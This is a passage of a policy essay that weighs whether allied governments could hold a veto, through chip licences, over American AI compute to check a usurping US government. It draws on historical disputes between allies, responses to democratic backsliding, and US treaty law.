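Britain decided in January 2020 to let Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of its 5G mobile networks. American officials had warned that this could damage intelligence sharing, and 38 Conservative MPs rebelled over it in March, but the government kept its policy. In May the United States restricted the use of American technology to make chips for Huawei. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to switch to parts whose security the Centre could not vouch for. In July the government banned new purchases of Huawei 5G equipment from the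 end of the year and told operators to remove the company's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

Washington had changed the facts behind Britain's decision. Ministers could sincerely say they were following technical advice, even though an American rule had created the risk the advice described. A captured government could similarly change the facts for a keyholder by moving hospitals and banks onto the locked chips. An honest official in London might then have to advise the cabinet to sign.

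Canada's motive for backing down is clearer. It planned to start collecting a 3 per cent tax on large technology companies' Canadian revenue on 30 June 2025. Most of the companies were American, and Canada's finance minister had insisted that month that the tax would go ahead. On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax and promised to announce new tariffs within a week. Canada withdrew the tax on 29 June, giving up an expected C$7.2 billion over five years, and said it wanted the talks to resume. They did, but on 1 August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25 to 35 per cent.

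### The pipeline that Reagan could not stop

European governments refused outright to go along with American sanctions in 1982. Companies in France, Britain, Italy and West Germany had contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to western Europe. In June, six months after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Reagan extended the sanctions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European firms using American technology under licence.

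All four governments backed the contracts. Britain used a 1980 law against foreign interference in its trade, and France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American company, to deliver its compressors. Washington cut several of the firms off from American goods. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November in return for little more than an agreement to study controls on trade with the Soviet bloc.

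The Europeans had jobs and gas supplies to protect, and they resented an American president giving orders to companies on their soil. Reagan had also weakened his case by letting American farmers sell grain to the Soviet Union. Perhaps most important, the four governments resisted together, so Washington could not punish one of them as an example to the rest.

| Dispute | American pressure | What the ally did | Time taken | Ally's own reasons to agree |
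|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch chip machines, 2022–23 | Lobbying | Adopted its own controls | Almost 11 months | Fear of Chinese weapons |
| Japanese chip equipment, 2022–23 | Lobbying | Adopted its own controls | 9½ months | The same fear, with China next door |
| Huawei in Britain, 2020 | Warnings, then a rule on Huawei's chips | Reversed its decision | 5½ months | Advice that the new rule made Huawei riskier |
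| Canadian digital tax, 2025 | End of trade talks, threat of tariffs | Withdrew the tax | 2 days | None apparent |
| Siberian pipeline, 1982 | Sanctions on European companies | Refused | Washington gave in after 5 months | Some concern about Poland |

By 2026 allies wanted access to American AI models, which gave them a new reason to stay on good terms with Washington. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the European Union was seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model while insisting that its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The Netherlands had already shown some independence. Heidlage and Kolluru's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* notes that it attended the launch of Pax Silica but did not sign the declaration, although five other countries did. Staying out of a non-binding declaration risks little, so this is weak evidence of how the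 Dutch would behave under a real threat.

### Whose permission an American bomber needs in Britain

The Iran war tested something much closer to an allied veto, because it involved consent to the use of American force. Britain and the United States announced in 1952 that American use of British bases would be a joint decision. That arrangement dates from an October 1951 understanding between Attlee's government and the Truman administration, and later leaders have reaffirmed it. It is a political understanding rather than a treaty, and no lock enforces it.

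In April 1986, Reagan asked Margaret Thatcher to let F-111 aircraft based in England bomb Libya. She hesitated, asked what the targets were, and agreed to a raid on targets linked to terrorism. France and Spain refused to let the bombers cross their territory, but the raid went ahead on a route around them that added more than 2,000 miles to the round trip.

### Britain moves from no to a limited yes

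Before Israel and the United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, Britain had turned down Trump's request to use its bases to support the war. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) suggests that the government's chief lawyer may have advised that the attack was unlawful. Under the UN's definition of aggression, a state must not let another use its territory to commit aggression against a third, so agreeing could have made Britain partly responsible for the attack.

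Britain's complete refusal ended a day into the war, on 1 March, when Prime Minister Keir Starmer agreed to American strikes from British bases for the "specific and limited defensive purpose" of destroying Iranian missiles in their depots or launchers. He explained in a message, reported in Reuters' *UK's Starmer says US can use British bases for defensive strikes* (2026), that Iran had hit airports and hotels where British citizens were staying and that Gulf governments had asked Britain for more help. On 20 March the government widened the permission to cover missile sites that Iran was using against ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026) names the two bases as RAF Fairford in Gloucestershire and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean.

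Here too, it is hard to tell how far Starmer yielded to pressure and how far he was persuaded on the merits. Iran's retaliation changed the circumstances and gave him a legal argument he had lacked the day before. But Chatham House thinks the arrangement was also meant to soothe Trump, who was furious about the first refusal, and reports that London negotiated it with Washington. A second Chatham House article, *Starmer’s handling of Trump and Iran reflects public opinion* (2026), describes "gradual concessions". It also cites polling in which 59 per cent of British voters opposed the war, which gave Starmer a domestic political reason to concede as little as he could.

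Britain's limits were also hard to police. Britain let aircraft flying from its bases attack only missile sites that Iran had used against countries not previously involved in the war, not those that threatened only Israel or American troops. Chatham House doubts that anyone could sort the sites this way in practice, or that American pilots would willingly spare launchers aimed at their own comrades. An ally that licensed compute for some purposes but not others would face the same trouble with less evidence to work from, because a bombing leaves physical damage at a known location.

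The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, kept Starmer's policy and its limits. After American operations resumed in July, Trump pressed him to keep the bases available, according to a Telegraph report cited by El Balad's *تعرف على القواعد البريطانية التي ستنطلق منها المقاتلات الأمريكية لقصف إيران*. i24NEWS's *Burnham approves use of UK bases for some US strikes on Iran* (2026) dates his approval to 21 July. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Approves US Use of UK Bases for Iran Strikes*, Britain had also declined to let B-2 bombers fly offensive missions from Diego Garcia, so it had agreed to much less than Washington wanted.

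By autumn the permission mattered less. All the American bombers left Fairford in early October amid fears of an attack on the base. There were twelve, according to Știrile ProTV's *Retragere de ultimă oră a SUA dintr-o mare bază militară din Europa*, and the Pentagon said they had gone home. Britain had not withdrawn its consent. In November Trump called the war "effectively over", according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Downing Street insists British air bases are safe*.

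### Spain refuses Rota and Morón

American forces have used the naval base at Rota and the air base at Morón, in southern Spain, since 1953. The bases remain under Spanish command, and the two countries' 1988 defence agreement requires Spain to authorise any use beyond the agreed purposes. On 2 March Spain's foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, said the United States could not use them for strikes that the UN Charter did not cover. *A rift between Spain and Trump widens over Spanish opposition* (Macias, 2026) reports that the American military had moved more than a dozen refuelling aircraft out of Spain over the preceding weekend because they could not fly their missions from there.

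The next day Trump said he would "cut off all trade with Spain". He claimed he did not need Spain's permission: "We could just fly in and use it." He added that nobody would tell the United States not to, but that the country didn't have to do so. *Spain denies cooperating with U.S. military operations in Middle East* (Wilson, Madhani and Naishadham, 2026) reports that a White House spokeswoman then announced that Spain had agreed to cooperate, and that Albares denied it within moments, saying Spain's position had "not changed one iota".

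Trump never tested his claim about the bases. It was not absurd, because Americans were already inside them, but flying combat missions from a base under Spanish command would have meant openly defying an ally's officers on their own soil, and every other country that hosts American troops would have noticed. In a data centre in Virginia, an American government would be on its own soil and would only have to ignore the requirement for a foreign signature.

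One advantage of a lock over a promise is that a false announcement could not open it. When the White House falsely told reporters that Spain had agreed, a base commander who believed the claim might have acted on it. A chip would accept only a valid signature from Madrid.

### What became of the trade threat

The United States did not cut off trade with Spain. Trade carried on as normal after the March threat, according to tv3.lt's *Iš Europos*. On 8 July, at a NATO summit in Ankara, Trump again told his treasury secretary to end all trade with Spain, this time complaining mainly about its defence spending. He soon softened his tone (Wandler, *Spanien und der US-Präsident*, 2026), and Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called relations "very positive" (Euronews, *Sánchez says US-Spain ties positive after Trump threat to cut trade*, 2026). Calvo and Muñoz (2026) titled their review of the dispute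 that week *Mucho ruido y poco impacto* ("much noise and little impact").

Spain had unusual protection. The EU negotiates trade for all 27 members, so Washington could not easily single one out, and the European Commission said it was "ready to act if necessary", according to AFP's *EU says 'ready' to defend interests after Trump Spain threat* (2026). Spain's goods exports to the United States were also only about 1 per cent of its GDP. Canada, by contrast, sends the United States about three-quarters of its goods exports, which may largely explain why it gave up its tax so fast. An embargo on Spain would also have hurt American exporters. The United States ran a surplus of about $3 billion on $75 billion of trade with Spain in 2025, according to 45eNord.ca's *Ce que l’armée américaine pourrait perdre si Trump suspendait ses échanges commerciaux* (2026).

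Trump also raised the possibility of withdrawing American forces from their bases in Spain. Vice-President María Jesús Montero urged "absolute calm" and repeated that Spain would not authorise the use of the bases for an illegal war, according to Sur in English's *Montero calls for ‘prudence’ amid Trump threat to withdraw from Spanish bases* (2026). By leaving Rota, the US Navy would have lost a port at the mouth of the Mediterranean.

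A less publicized measure came closer to taking effect. On 14 October the US Federal Maritime Commission proposed charging Spanish-flagged ships $200,000 each time they entered an American port from abroad, and restricting imports of Spanish olive oil, cosmetics, ceramics and other goods. The figures in PortNews' *US regulator proposes $200,000 fee on Spanish ships* (2026) add up to about $3.1 billion of American imports in the affected categories in 2025. The proposal also confirms that no embargo was in force, since an embargo would already have stopped these imports.

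The proposed US fees on Spanish-flagged ships were a response to a different refusal. The Maritime Executive's *US Plans Fees Citing Evidence of Spain’s Restrictive Port Practices* (2026) reports that Spain turned away three American-flagged ships in November 2024. Activists said the ships were carrying military supplies for Israel, which the shipping company disputed. The investigation began that December, before Trump returned to office. Public comments were open until 14 December 2026, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Agency Proposes Fees on Spanish-Flagged Ships Calling at US Ports* (2026), so nobody had yet paid a fee. But the Federal Maritime Commission did impose one on Japanese carriers in 1997, so allies have more reason to fear a formal legal process, even a slow one, than a remark at a summit.

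### The refusal may end with the government

Spain was still refusing in October, when Albares defended the refusal in an interview reported in Lebanon24's *Foreign Policy*. Sánchez lost an early election on 29 November. The conservative Popular Party had backed the American campaign in March, and together with the far-right Vox it won enough seats to govern. Trump congratulated the Popular Party's leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, on a "very big and important win", according to Africanews' *Spain set for sharp turn in immigration policy after conservatives take power* (2026).

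In early December Sánchez was running a caretaker government and the two parties had not yet reached an agreement. Feijóo's manifesto promised to restore ties with Washington, as laSexta's *De la relación con Marruecos a la "masacre" de Gaza* reports. Policy on the use of Rota and Morón could be among the first to change, according to an analysis in The Conversation that enikos.gr's *Ισπανία* summarises.

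There is little sign that voters punished Sánchez for refusing, since many seem to have cared more about the cost of living. The episode still points to a problem for an allied veto, because an ally's refusal lasts only as long as its government does, and a monthly licence would give the next cabinet an early chance to say yes. A captured government with enough unlocked chips to get by could wait for a friendlier cabinet, or help one win.

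### Why a base is easier to refuse than a data centre

Spanish soldiers could see which aircraft were on the runway at Morón, and Spain could have protested or blocked the gates if the United States had ignored its refusal. Allies would have no such presence at most American data centres.

Spain's refusal also caused Washington little trouble. The refuelling aircraft went elsewhere, and Germany let American forces use its bases, for which Trump praised it. A president who can work around an ally has little reason to start a trade war with it. If a hundred thousand AI chips had needed Spain's signature to keep running, the threats would probably have been heavier and more likely to be carried out. Spain's success is therefore too hopeful a guide to how an allied keyholder would fare.

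A foreign war also gave the allies public reasons to refuse. Chatham House notes that countries routinely deny their bases to foreign forces for aggressive operations, and the allies could cite a rule in the UN Charter. No comparable rule forbids an ally from licensing computers for a president who has ignored a court at home.

Germany, Britain and Spain responded differently to similar requests from Washington, which is evidence against the fear that American pressure would make every keyholder give in together.

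### When their own independence is at stake

Forethought argues that allies would have a stronger reason to resist a capture of the United States than they have to resist Washington in an ordinary dispute, because the captors could use American AI to dominate other countries next. The closest recent test is Greenland, a Danish territory that Trump publicly threatened to seize. European governments, including Britain's, sided with Denmark. Chatham House's *Sánchez's principled stand against Trump matters* (2026) concludes that a quick, united European response can make him reconsider. The article is also an appeal for European unity, and Trump may have had other reasons to back down, but no European government offered him the island in exchange for lower tariffs.

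Canada is a troubling counterexample. In early 2025 Trump repeatedly said that it should become the fifty-first American state, a direct challenge to its independence. Canada still gave up its tax within two days that June. It may have been saving its resistance for something more important, but a frightened cabinet could use the same reasoning to give in on each monthly licence.

Allies also defend themselves more readily than they defend one another. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz was sitting beside Trump in the Oval Office when Trump threatened to end trade with Spain. Merz did not object, and said that he and others were trying to persuade Spain to spend more on defence. Chatham House suggests Merz wanted to protect the EU's trade deal and German industry. In a capture, a keyholder would weigh a tariff that might arrive next week against a danger to its independence that might arrive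 in several years, if at all. A usurper could make the choice harder by promising to honour every American commitment abroad.

Forethought is probably right that allies would resist more if they believed their independence was at stake, but many might not believe it until they had already signed several times. Britain's permission and Spain's refusal both lasted for months, which suggests that a keyholder's first answer matters a lot.

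A treaty could make that first refusal easier. The Ministerial Code requires British ministers to comply with international law, which gave Starmer a reason to refuse beyond his own opinion of Trump. If a compute treaty obliged keyholders to withhold their signatures when, say, an American president cancelled an election, a nervous prime minister could tell Washington that he was legally required to refuse. A captured American government would presumably threaten him anyway, but if he wanted to give in, he would first have to explain to his own parliament why he was breaking a treaty.

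## Whether democracies act when an ally's democracy erodes

A treaty that required allies to withhold their signatures if American democracy failed would also require them to judge whether it had failed. Democratic governments dislike making that judgement about one another. Since 1967 they have usually made it late, and they have been slowest when an elected government weakened its courts one law at a time.

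### The colonels in NATO

On 21 April 1967, five weeks before a general election, Greek army officers seized power and cancelled the vote. NATO had few ways to respond. Its founding treaty mentions democracy and individual liberty, but Portugal was a dictatorship when it signed, and the treaty has no clause for suspending or expelling a member. NATO also decides by consensus, so Greece could have blocked any formal measure against itself.

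Individual NATO members could still act. The United States stopped sending heavy weapons to Greece within weeks of the coup, but it lifted the ban in September 1970, while the junta was still in power. It wanted Greek ports for its Mediterranean fleet, and the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967 had made them look more valuable. Denmark and Norway criticised the junta at NATO meetings, but NATO as a body did nothing.

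The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, went further. Any state that had joined its human rights convention could bring a complaint against another without a vote. Denmark, Norway and Sweden brought complaints against Greece in September 1967, and the Netherlands followed a week later. Investigators heard dozens of witnesses and concluded in November 1969 that no emergency had justified suspending rights and that the Greek authorities practised torture. Greece left the organisation that December, just before a vote on suspending its membership. The junta fell only in July 1974, after its own coup in Cyprus provoked a Turkish invasion.

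The four complainants could act without anyone's permission, had little to lose in Greece, and could leave the verdict to an independent body. An ally with its own veto over American compute could also act alone, but it would have far more to lose.

### Turkey's generals and Turkey's decrees

American military aid to Turkey rose after Turkish generals took power in September 1980. The United States had just lost Iran as an ally, and Soviet troops were in Afghanistan. Within six weeks of the coup, the generals dropped Turkey's objection to Greece's return to NATO's military command, which Greece had left in 1974. Many allied officials credited them with ending street violence that had killed thousands. Five European states took Turkey to the European Commission of Human Rights almost 22 months after the coup, and settled in 1985 in return for promises that included lifting martial law.

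Turkey's purges of 2016 were harder to judge because they followed a failed coup that July, in which some 250 people died. The elected government then dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by emergency decree, and allies could not easily tell how much of this was self-defence. They also needed Turkey, which was holding back migrants under a deal with the EU and hosting American aircraft that were bombing Islamic State. NATO took no action. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly put Turkey back under monitoring nine months after the coup attempt, and Turkey's talks on joining the EU stalled.

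### Poland, Hungary and Article 7

Article 7 of the EU treaty allows member states to suspend one another's voting rights. Four-fifths of the governments can declare a clear risk that a member will seriously breach the EU's values. Before sanctions can be imposed, every government except the accused must agree that the breach is serious and persistent.

The European Commission began a case against Poland in December 2017, two years after the Polish government began taking control of the constitutional court. The European Parliament began one against Hungary in September 2018, eight years after Viktor Orbán returned to power. LB.ua's *депутати Європарламенту готуються припинити ядерну опцію за статтею 7 проти Угорщини* (2026) notes that these are the only two cases ever opened and that neither reached sanctions. According to Népszava's *Magyar Péter az Európai Parlament elnökével tárgyalt*,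 EU governments held regular hearings on Hungary but never voted, because they could not get four-fifths support. Poland and Hungary had also each promised to veto sanctions against the other.

Party loyalty also protected Orbán. His party, Fidesz, belonged to the European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group, until 2021. Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian socialist in the Parliament, accused the group of having looked away for more than a decade, according to tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac, no u Bruxellesu nema suglasnosti*.

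Withholding money had more effect. The EU's Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day from October 2021 for ignoring an order to suspend a disciplinary body for judges, and the Commission deducted unpaid fines from Poland's EU funds. In December 2022, EU governments froze funds for Hungary over corruption. Népszava contrasts the specific conditions attached to money with Article 7, which it calls a purely political process. After Orbán lost office, the new government had 27 main targets and more than 100 others to meet, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*. Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026) reports that the government amended more than 100 pieces of legislation within months.

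Dobrev claims that Orbán's system could not survive without EU money and collapsed soon after the EU stopped paying. But he stayed in office for more than three years after the freeze, and Hungarians had other reasons to vote against him. He did pass a judicial reform in 2023 to get some of the money released, although, as described earlier, the Commission may have released it too soon. His successor made most of the repairs.

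| Case | First formal step by an international body or its members | Delay | Main reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, 1967 coup | Complaint by three Nordic states | 5 months | Ports for the American fleet |
| Turkey, 1980 coup | Complaint by five states | Almost 22 months | Iran and Afghanistan |
| Turkey, 2016 purges | Council of Europe monitoring | 9 months | Migrants and air bases |
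| Poland, from 2015 | Article 7 case | 2 years | Hungary's promised veto |
| Hungary, from 2010 | Article 7 case | 8 years | Party ties, and Poland's promised veto |

### Who gets punished

The pattern in these cases also appears in larger studies. In *Credible Commitments?* (2019), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used data on suspensions worldwide between 1980 and 2010 to study why international organisations with democratic rules suspend some backsliding members and spare others. They concluded that geopolitics and the organisations' own rules help explain the difference. In *Who Is Punished?* (2010), Donno found that regional organisations vary greatly in whether they respond at all, even in mostly democratic regions. She argued that rival strategic interests and uncertainty about the facts both discourage a response, and that election observers can help by reducing the uncertainty.

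A working paper by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that suspension hurts a country's reputation, especially if its economy is weak. But suspension by itself had no effect on the country's level of democracy, the time to its next election or its risk of civil war. Corda (2026) studied every set of sanctions that outsiders imposed on African countries to promote democracy between 1990 and 2021, and accounted for the fact that governments choose whom to sanction. She warns that such sanctions can be counterproductive. West Africa's regional bloc, ECOWAS, has repeatedly used suspensions and sanctions without restoring any ousted government, according to IPS Journal's *Not every crisis needs a gun*.

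These results are less damaging to the case for an allied veto than they seem, because suspensions and sanctions are meant to change a government's behaviour, whereas a veto on compute only has to deny it the machines. A veto could therefore work even if a usurper never changed his mind. The evidence on which governments escape punishment is more worrying, because no NATO member has more strategic value to the others than the United States.

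### What allies have done about American disputes

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his election defeat. Allied leaders objected within hours. Boris Johnson called the scenes disgraceful, Angela Merkel said she regretted that Trump had not conceded, and NATO's secretary general said everyone must respect the result. No ally announced any change in defence or intelligence cooperation. Congress confirmed the result that night and Joe Biden took office two weeks later, so the allies never had to decide whether to do more.

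With monthly licences, allied governments would have had to decide sooner. Two or three renewals would have come due in the 78 days between the 2020 election and Biden's inauguration, while Trump, still the lawful president, disputed his defeat and lost dozens of lawsuits over it. Refusing in December would have been premature, and by 7 January, the day after the Capitol riot, a refusal would have stopped compute that Biden was about to inherit.

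The Netherlands is the clearest case of an ally withholding something over American domestic politics. DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025) reported that the two Dutch intelligence services had not reduced cooperation as of April 2025, and a source cited overriding interests. By October the services had reduced it. Their directors said in DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025) that they now decided case by case what to share, and were alert to the politicisation of intelligence and to human rights violations. "That we sometimes don't tell things anymore, that is true," said Peter Reesink, who ran the military service.

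Reesink's admission shows that a close ally can change its conduct within nine months because of how an American president governs, without waiting for proof that he has broken the system. But the Dutch could withhold a report unnoticed and kept sharing others, whereas an ally that refused to sign a licence would have to do so openly and would stop the supply of chips.

In September 2026, ODIHR, the election office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), announced that the United States, an OSCE member, had not invited it to observe the November midterms (ODIHR, 2026). The OSCE had observed 12 American federal elections since 2002. ODIHR called the lack of an invitation regrettable and contrary to a commitment that all OSCE members made in 1990. The White House replied that Americans could oversee their own elections (Heilprin, *White House defends excluding OSCE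 observers at U.S. midterms*, 2026). In December 2025, the United States had told the OSCE to cut its budget and stop trying to reshape its members' domestic politics (444, *Az EBESZ megfigyelői idén először nem lesznek ott az amerikai félidős választásokon*, 2026).

The midterms went ahead on 3 November. Yeni Şafak's *European leaders hail US midterm results as 'victory for democracy'* reports that the president's party lost both houses of Congress, that Trump accepted the results, and that Andy Burnham welcomed them. Excluding the observers, whatever the reason, did not stop voters from defeating the governing party.

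### Why refusal looks partisan

Some allied leaders openly celebrated that defeat. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that "today democracy has won in America" (News, *European leaders offer mixed reactions to Democrats victory in US midterm elections*, 2026). Spain's Pedro Sánchez predicted a similar result in his own election that month (Lawless and Gillies, *World leaders who sparred with Trump express relief mixed with caution*, 2026). If either man had refused a licence in October, Republicans could have called the refusal interference on behalf of the Democrats, and many American voters would have believed them.

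Other governments were careful to avoid this. Xinhua's *Europe welcomes Democrats' midterm win, but sees little relief ahead* (2026) reports that Germany's coordinator for transatlantic cooperation, Metin Hakverdi, said his country must not limit its contacts to one political camp. This is sensible diplomacy, but a keyholder that took the same approach would find it very hard to declare an American president illegitimate.

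Gradual erosion of a democracy is easier to dispute than a coup with soldiers in the streets, and it is common. In the Varieties of Democracy dataset, which tracks political institutions worldwide, about two-thirds of the episodes in which a country became more autocratic involved no change of regime. In *Alarm or Caution*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Somer and McCoy (2026) call the confusion that gradual erosion causes "regime uncertainty". They explain that when a court or a ministry acts against a leader, some people see normal oversight and others see officials abusing their power to punish an opponent. This uncertainty divides even those who want to defend democracy, and separates them from the wider public.

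Hungary shows that repairing a democracy can cause the same argument. The new government cut short the terms of four constitutional judges in September 2026. Origo's *Brüsszel megdicsérte a Tisza-kormányt az LMBTQ-jogok kiterjesztése miatt* (2026) reports that Kinga Gál, a Fidesz member of the European Parliament, accused the EU of applauding measures that would cripple the opposition. Magyar Nemzet's *Orbán Viktor politikáját is példaként említette, amikor nekiment Brüsszelnek az osztrák képviselő* (2026) reports that Patryk Jaki, a Polish conservative, complained that the EU had frozen Poland's money over similar acts. Both outlets are sympathetic to Fidesz, and there is a good case for removing loyalists Orbán appointed. But the charge of double standards is hard to dismiss when the European People's Party, in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary*, wants to close the case against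 a government led by one of its own member parties.

### Does an expiring licence solve the problem of inaction?

In almost every case so far, governments did nothing for months. If American chips needed a new licence every month, they would stop working if governments did nothing. After the Greek coup, for example, a monthly licence would have run out by 21 May 1967, four months before the Nordic states filed their complaint.

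A monthly licence helps after a sudden coup, because an undecided cabinet can wait for it to lapse. This advantage may be lost during a slow erosion, because officials will have signed many times before anything looks wrong. Between Orbán's return to office in May 2010 and the European Parliament's vote in September 2018, an ally would have signed about 100 monthly licences. No month contained an event as obvious as a coup, and each signature would have been a precedent for the next.

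Governments can keep a measure going for decades when renewal is routine. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, a rule Congress intended as a check. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and he and every president since have renewed it each year. The EU has to renew its main economic sanctions on Russia every six months, and has done so since 2015.

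Allies could make signing less automatic by comparing the United States with its condition when the treaty began, instead of with the previous month. Suppose officials score American institutions out of 100 and refuse to sign if the score falls by five points. If it falls by two points a month, a month-by-month comparison will never lead to a refusal, although the score drops by 24 points in a year. A comparison with the starting score will lead to a refusal in the third month, when the total drop reaches six points. However, an official who wants to avoid a quarrel can always score the institutions slightly too high.

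A cabinet could also be required to justify each renewal to its parliament in writing, or to put every sixth renewal to a vote. This would give opponents of a bad licence a regular chance to object, though most of these debates would probably be dull and poorly attended.

### Triggers agreed in advance

The more promising remedy is to agree, while relations are good, which events require a refusal. A short list would spare allies from judging the general health of American democracy and stop them from adding demands later. LB.ua reports that Tineke Strik, who leads the European Parliament's work on Hungary, told Euronews she would assess a whole list of criteria before ending the Article 7 case, including the repeal of a law restricting children's access to LGBT content. The law may well breach EU values, but a compute treaty could not survive if keyholders treated such disputes as grounds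 for refusal.

| Trigger | Who could certify it | Risk of a false alarm | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A federal election does not take place on its legal date | Almost anyone | Low, except in a disaster | An unfair election |
| A defeated president stays in office after 20 January | Allied governments, from the count in Congress | Low, unless the count is in dispute | A president who rigged his victory |
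| Troops or police stop Congress from meeting | Members of Congress and reporters | Low | A Congress that meets and obeys |
| The president defies a final court ruling | American judges or a foreign panel | High | A court that the president controls |
| Washington excludes election observers | ODIHR | High | Any seizure of power between elections |

The first three would have detected the Greek and Turkish coups at once. They also fit the events of January 2021 fairly well. Rioters interrupted Congress for some hours, but it finished counting the electoral votes, and Trump left office on time. Even a test based on a missed election date has to allow for accidents, since Poland failed to hold a presidential election on 10 May 2020 because of the pandemic and held it seven weeks later.

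Defiance of a court is much harder to certify, though it sounds just as clear. On 10 April 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld an order for the government to "facilitate" the return of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had deported to El Salvador by mistake. Critics accused the administration of defying the ruling, but it argued that it was complying. It brought him back on 6 June to face criminal charges. At least one monthly renewal would have come due in those 57 days, and an ally would have had to decide what "facilitate" required. Poland's case was simpler because the court that gave the order could also rule that Poland had disobeyed it, and set the fine.

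The exclusion of observers would have been a false trigger in 2026. If it had required a refusal, allies would have begun shutting down American data centres six weeks before an election that the governing party lost. But if a treaty had relied on ODIHR to certify that the election was fair, there would have been no report to use. Excluding observers would work better as a warning that requires closer attention to the first three triggers.

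None of the three clearest triggers would have applied to Orbán, who never cancelled an election and left office when he lost one. This gap matters less while a country still holds real elections, because voters can remove a bad government without foreign help. It becomes serious if AI lets a president secure his position between elections. A president who takes office in January does not face a federal election for almost 22 months, and if he cancels it, he may by then have loyal AI systems running the police.

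A panel of senior judges from several allied countries could certify the harder cases, but only if it worked much faster than the investigators of the Greek junta, who took more than two years. It might have two weeks to rule, and the chips would run under a short licence until then. The United States would also have to accept the panel's authority before any crisis began. An administration that objects to foreign observers at an American election would object much more to foreign judges ruling that its president had broken American law.

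## Sovereignty and the United States Constitution

An American who fears a seizure of power might still oppose an allied veto, because it would let officials Americans did not elect stop American research, business and defence work. If a Dutch minister refused a licence and a hospital in Ohio lost the software that reads its scans, the patients could not vote him out, and their own representatives could only ask him to reconsider. In a war, a refusal could lead to American deaths. Even a conscientious minister would pose this problem, because his duty is to Dutch voters.

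American judges have raised a similar worry about a much milder arrangement, in which the outside decision-makers were American officials regulating American companies. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, let state regulators decide whether new firms needed access to the established companies' switches. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, rejected this in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). It warned that when an agency hands its decisions to outsiders, "lines of accountability may blur", and the outsiders may pursue their own aims.

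The objection is strongest when the allies and the American public disagree. If a president won a fair election after promising to end the veto, and the allies treated that promise as a sign of capture, they would be overriding the voters' choice in order to protect American democracy.

### What supporters can reply

Countries often limit themselves by treaty, and choosing to do so is an exercise of sovereignty. The United States has even let other countries limit what Americans make at home. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, it had to stop producing the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses that the member countries approved together. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the United States asked in February 2003 to use about 10,000 tonnes. The members deadlocked that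 November, and in March 2004 they approved 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 could be new production.

In the methyl bromide case, nobody abroad could switch off an American pesticide factory. A country can break an ordinary treaty and accept the consequences, but a lock inside the chips is meant to remove that choice. The methyl bromide decision also took 13 months, which is far too slow for a monthly licence.

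Supporters can also offer a narrow veto, which might cover only the largest clusters, allow only a two-week pause, or apply only after a listed event such as a cancelled election. Each limit makes the veto easier for Americans to accept but also weakens it as a constraint on a usurper.

The best reply to the sovereignty objection is that Americans could lose far more self-government to a president with unchecked AI than to a group of allies. Voters who dislike a treaty can elect people to end it, but they may never get another free vote if a president uses AI to seize power. This is a good reason to want some check that a president cannot remove, but it does not prove that allies should hold it. An allied refusal could stop the machines without reopening Congress. Americans would also live with the veto's drawbacks every month, while the danger might never arrive.

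### What a treaty can do

No American court appears to have ruled on a foreign government's veto over computers, so we can only predict how one would rule from cases on other subjects, such as birds, casinos and telephone switches.

A president could try to create the veto through a treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate, an agreement approved by simple majorities in both houses of Congress, or an agreement made without congressional approval. Simple majorities may be enough. In November 1996 the Justice Department advised that Congress could authorise an agreement that substantially changed American obligations under an earlier treaty, even one on arms control, according to a summary on the Medical and Public Health Law Site.

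The Supreme Court read the treaty power broadly in Missouri v. Holland (1920). Lower courts had struck down a federal law protecting migratory birds because it intruded on the powers of the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. The Court upheld that law. An allied veto would hardly need this broad reading, since Congress can already regulate large data centres as part of interstate commerce.

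Under Bond v. United States (2014), Congress would need to spell out which clusters an allied veto covered. Carol Anne Bond had spread toxic chemicals on a car door, a mailbox and a doorknob to hurt her husband's lover, and prosecutors charged her under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Court held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover a local assault. Three of the nine justices would have limited the treaty power itself.

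The Supreme Court set a firmer limit in Reid v. Covert (1957), when it threw out the military convictions of two American women for killing their husbands on bases in England and Japan. Agreements with those countries let the United States try such cases there, but the women had a constitutional right to a jury trial. Although only four justices joined the opinion that said no agreement with a foreign country could override the Constitution, that principle is now settled law.

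In Medellín v. Texas (2008), a president's own authority was not enough to make state courts follow an international ruling. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom the authorities had not told of their right to contact a consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's order bound Texas, because the treaties involved did not take effect in American courts by themselves and Congress had passed no law to carry them out.

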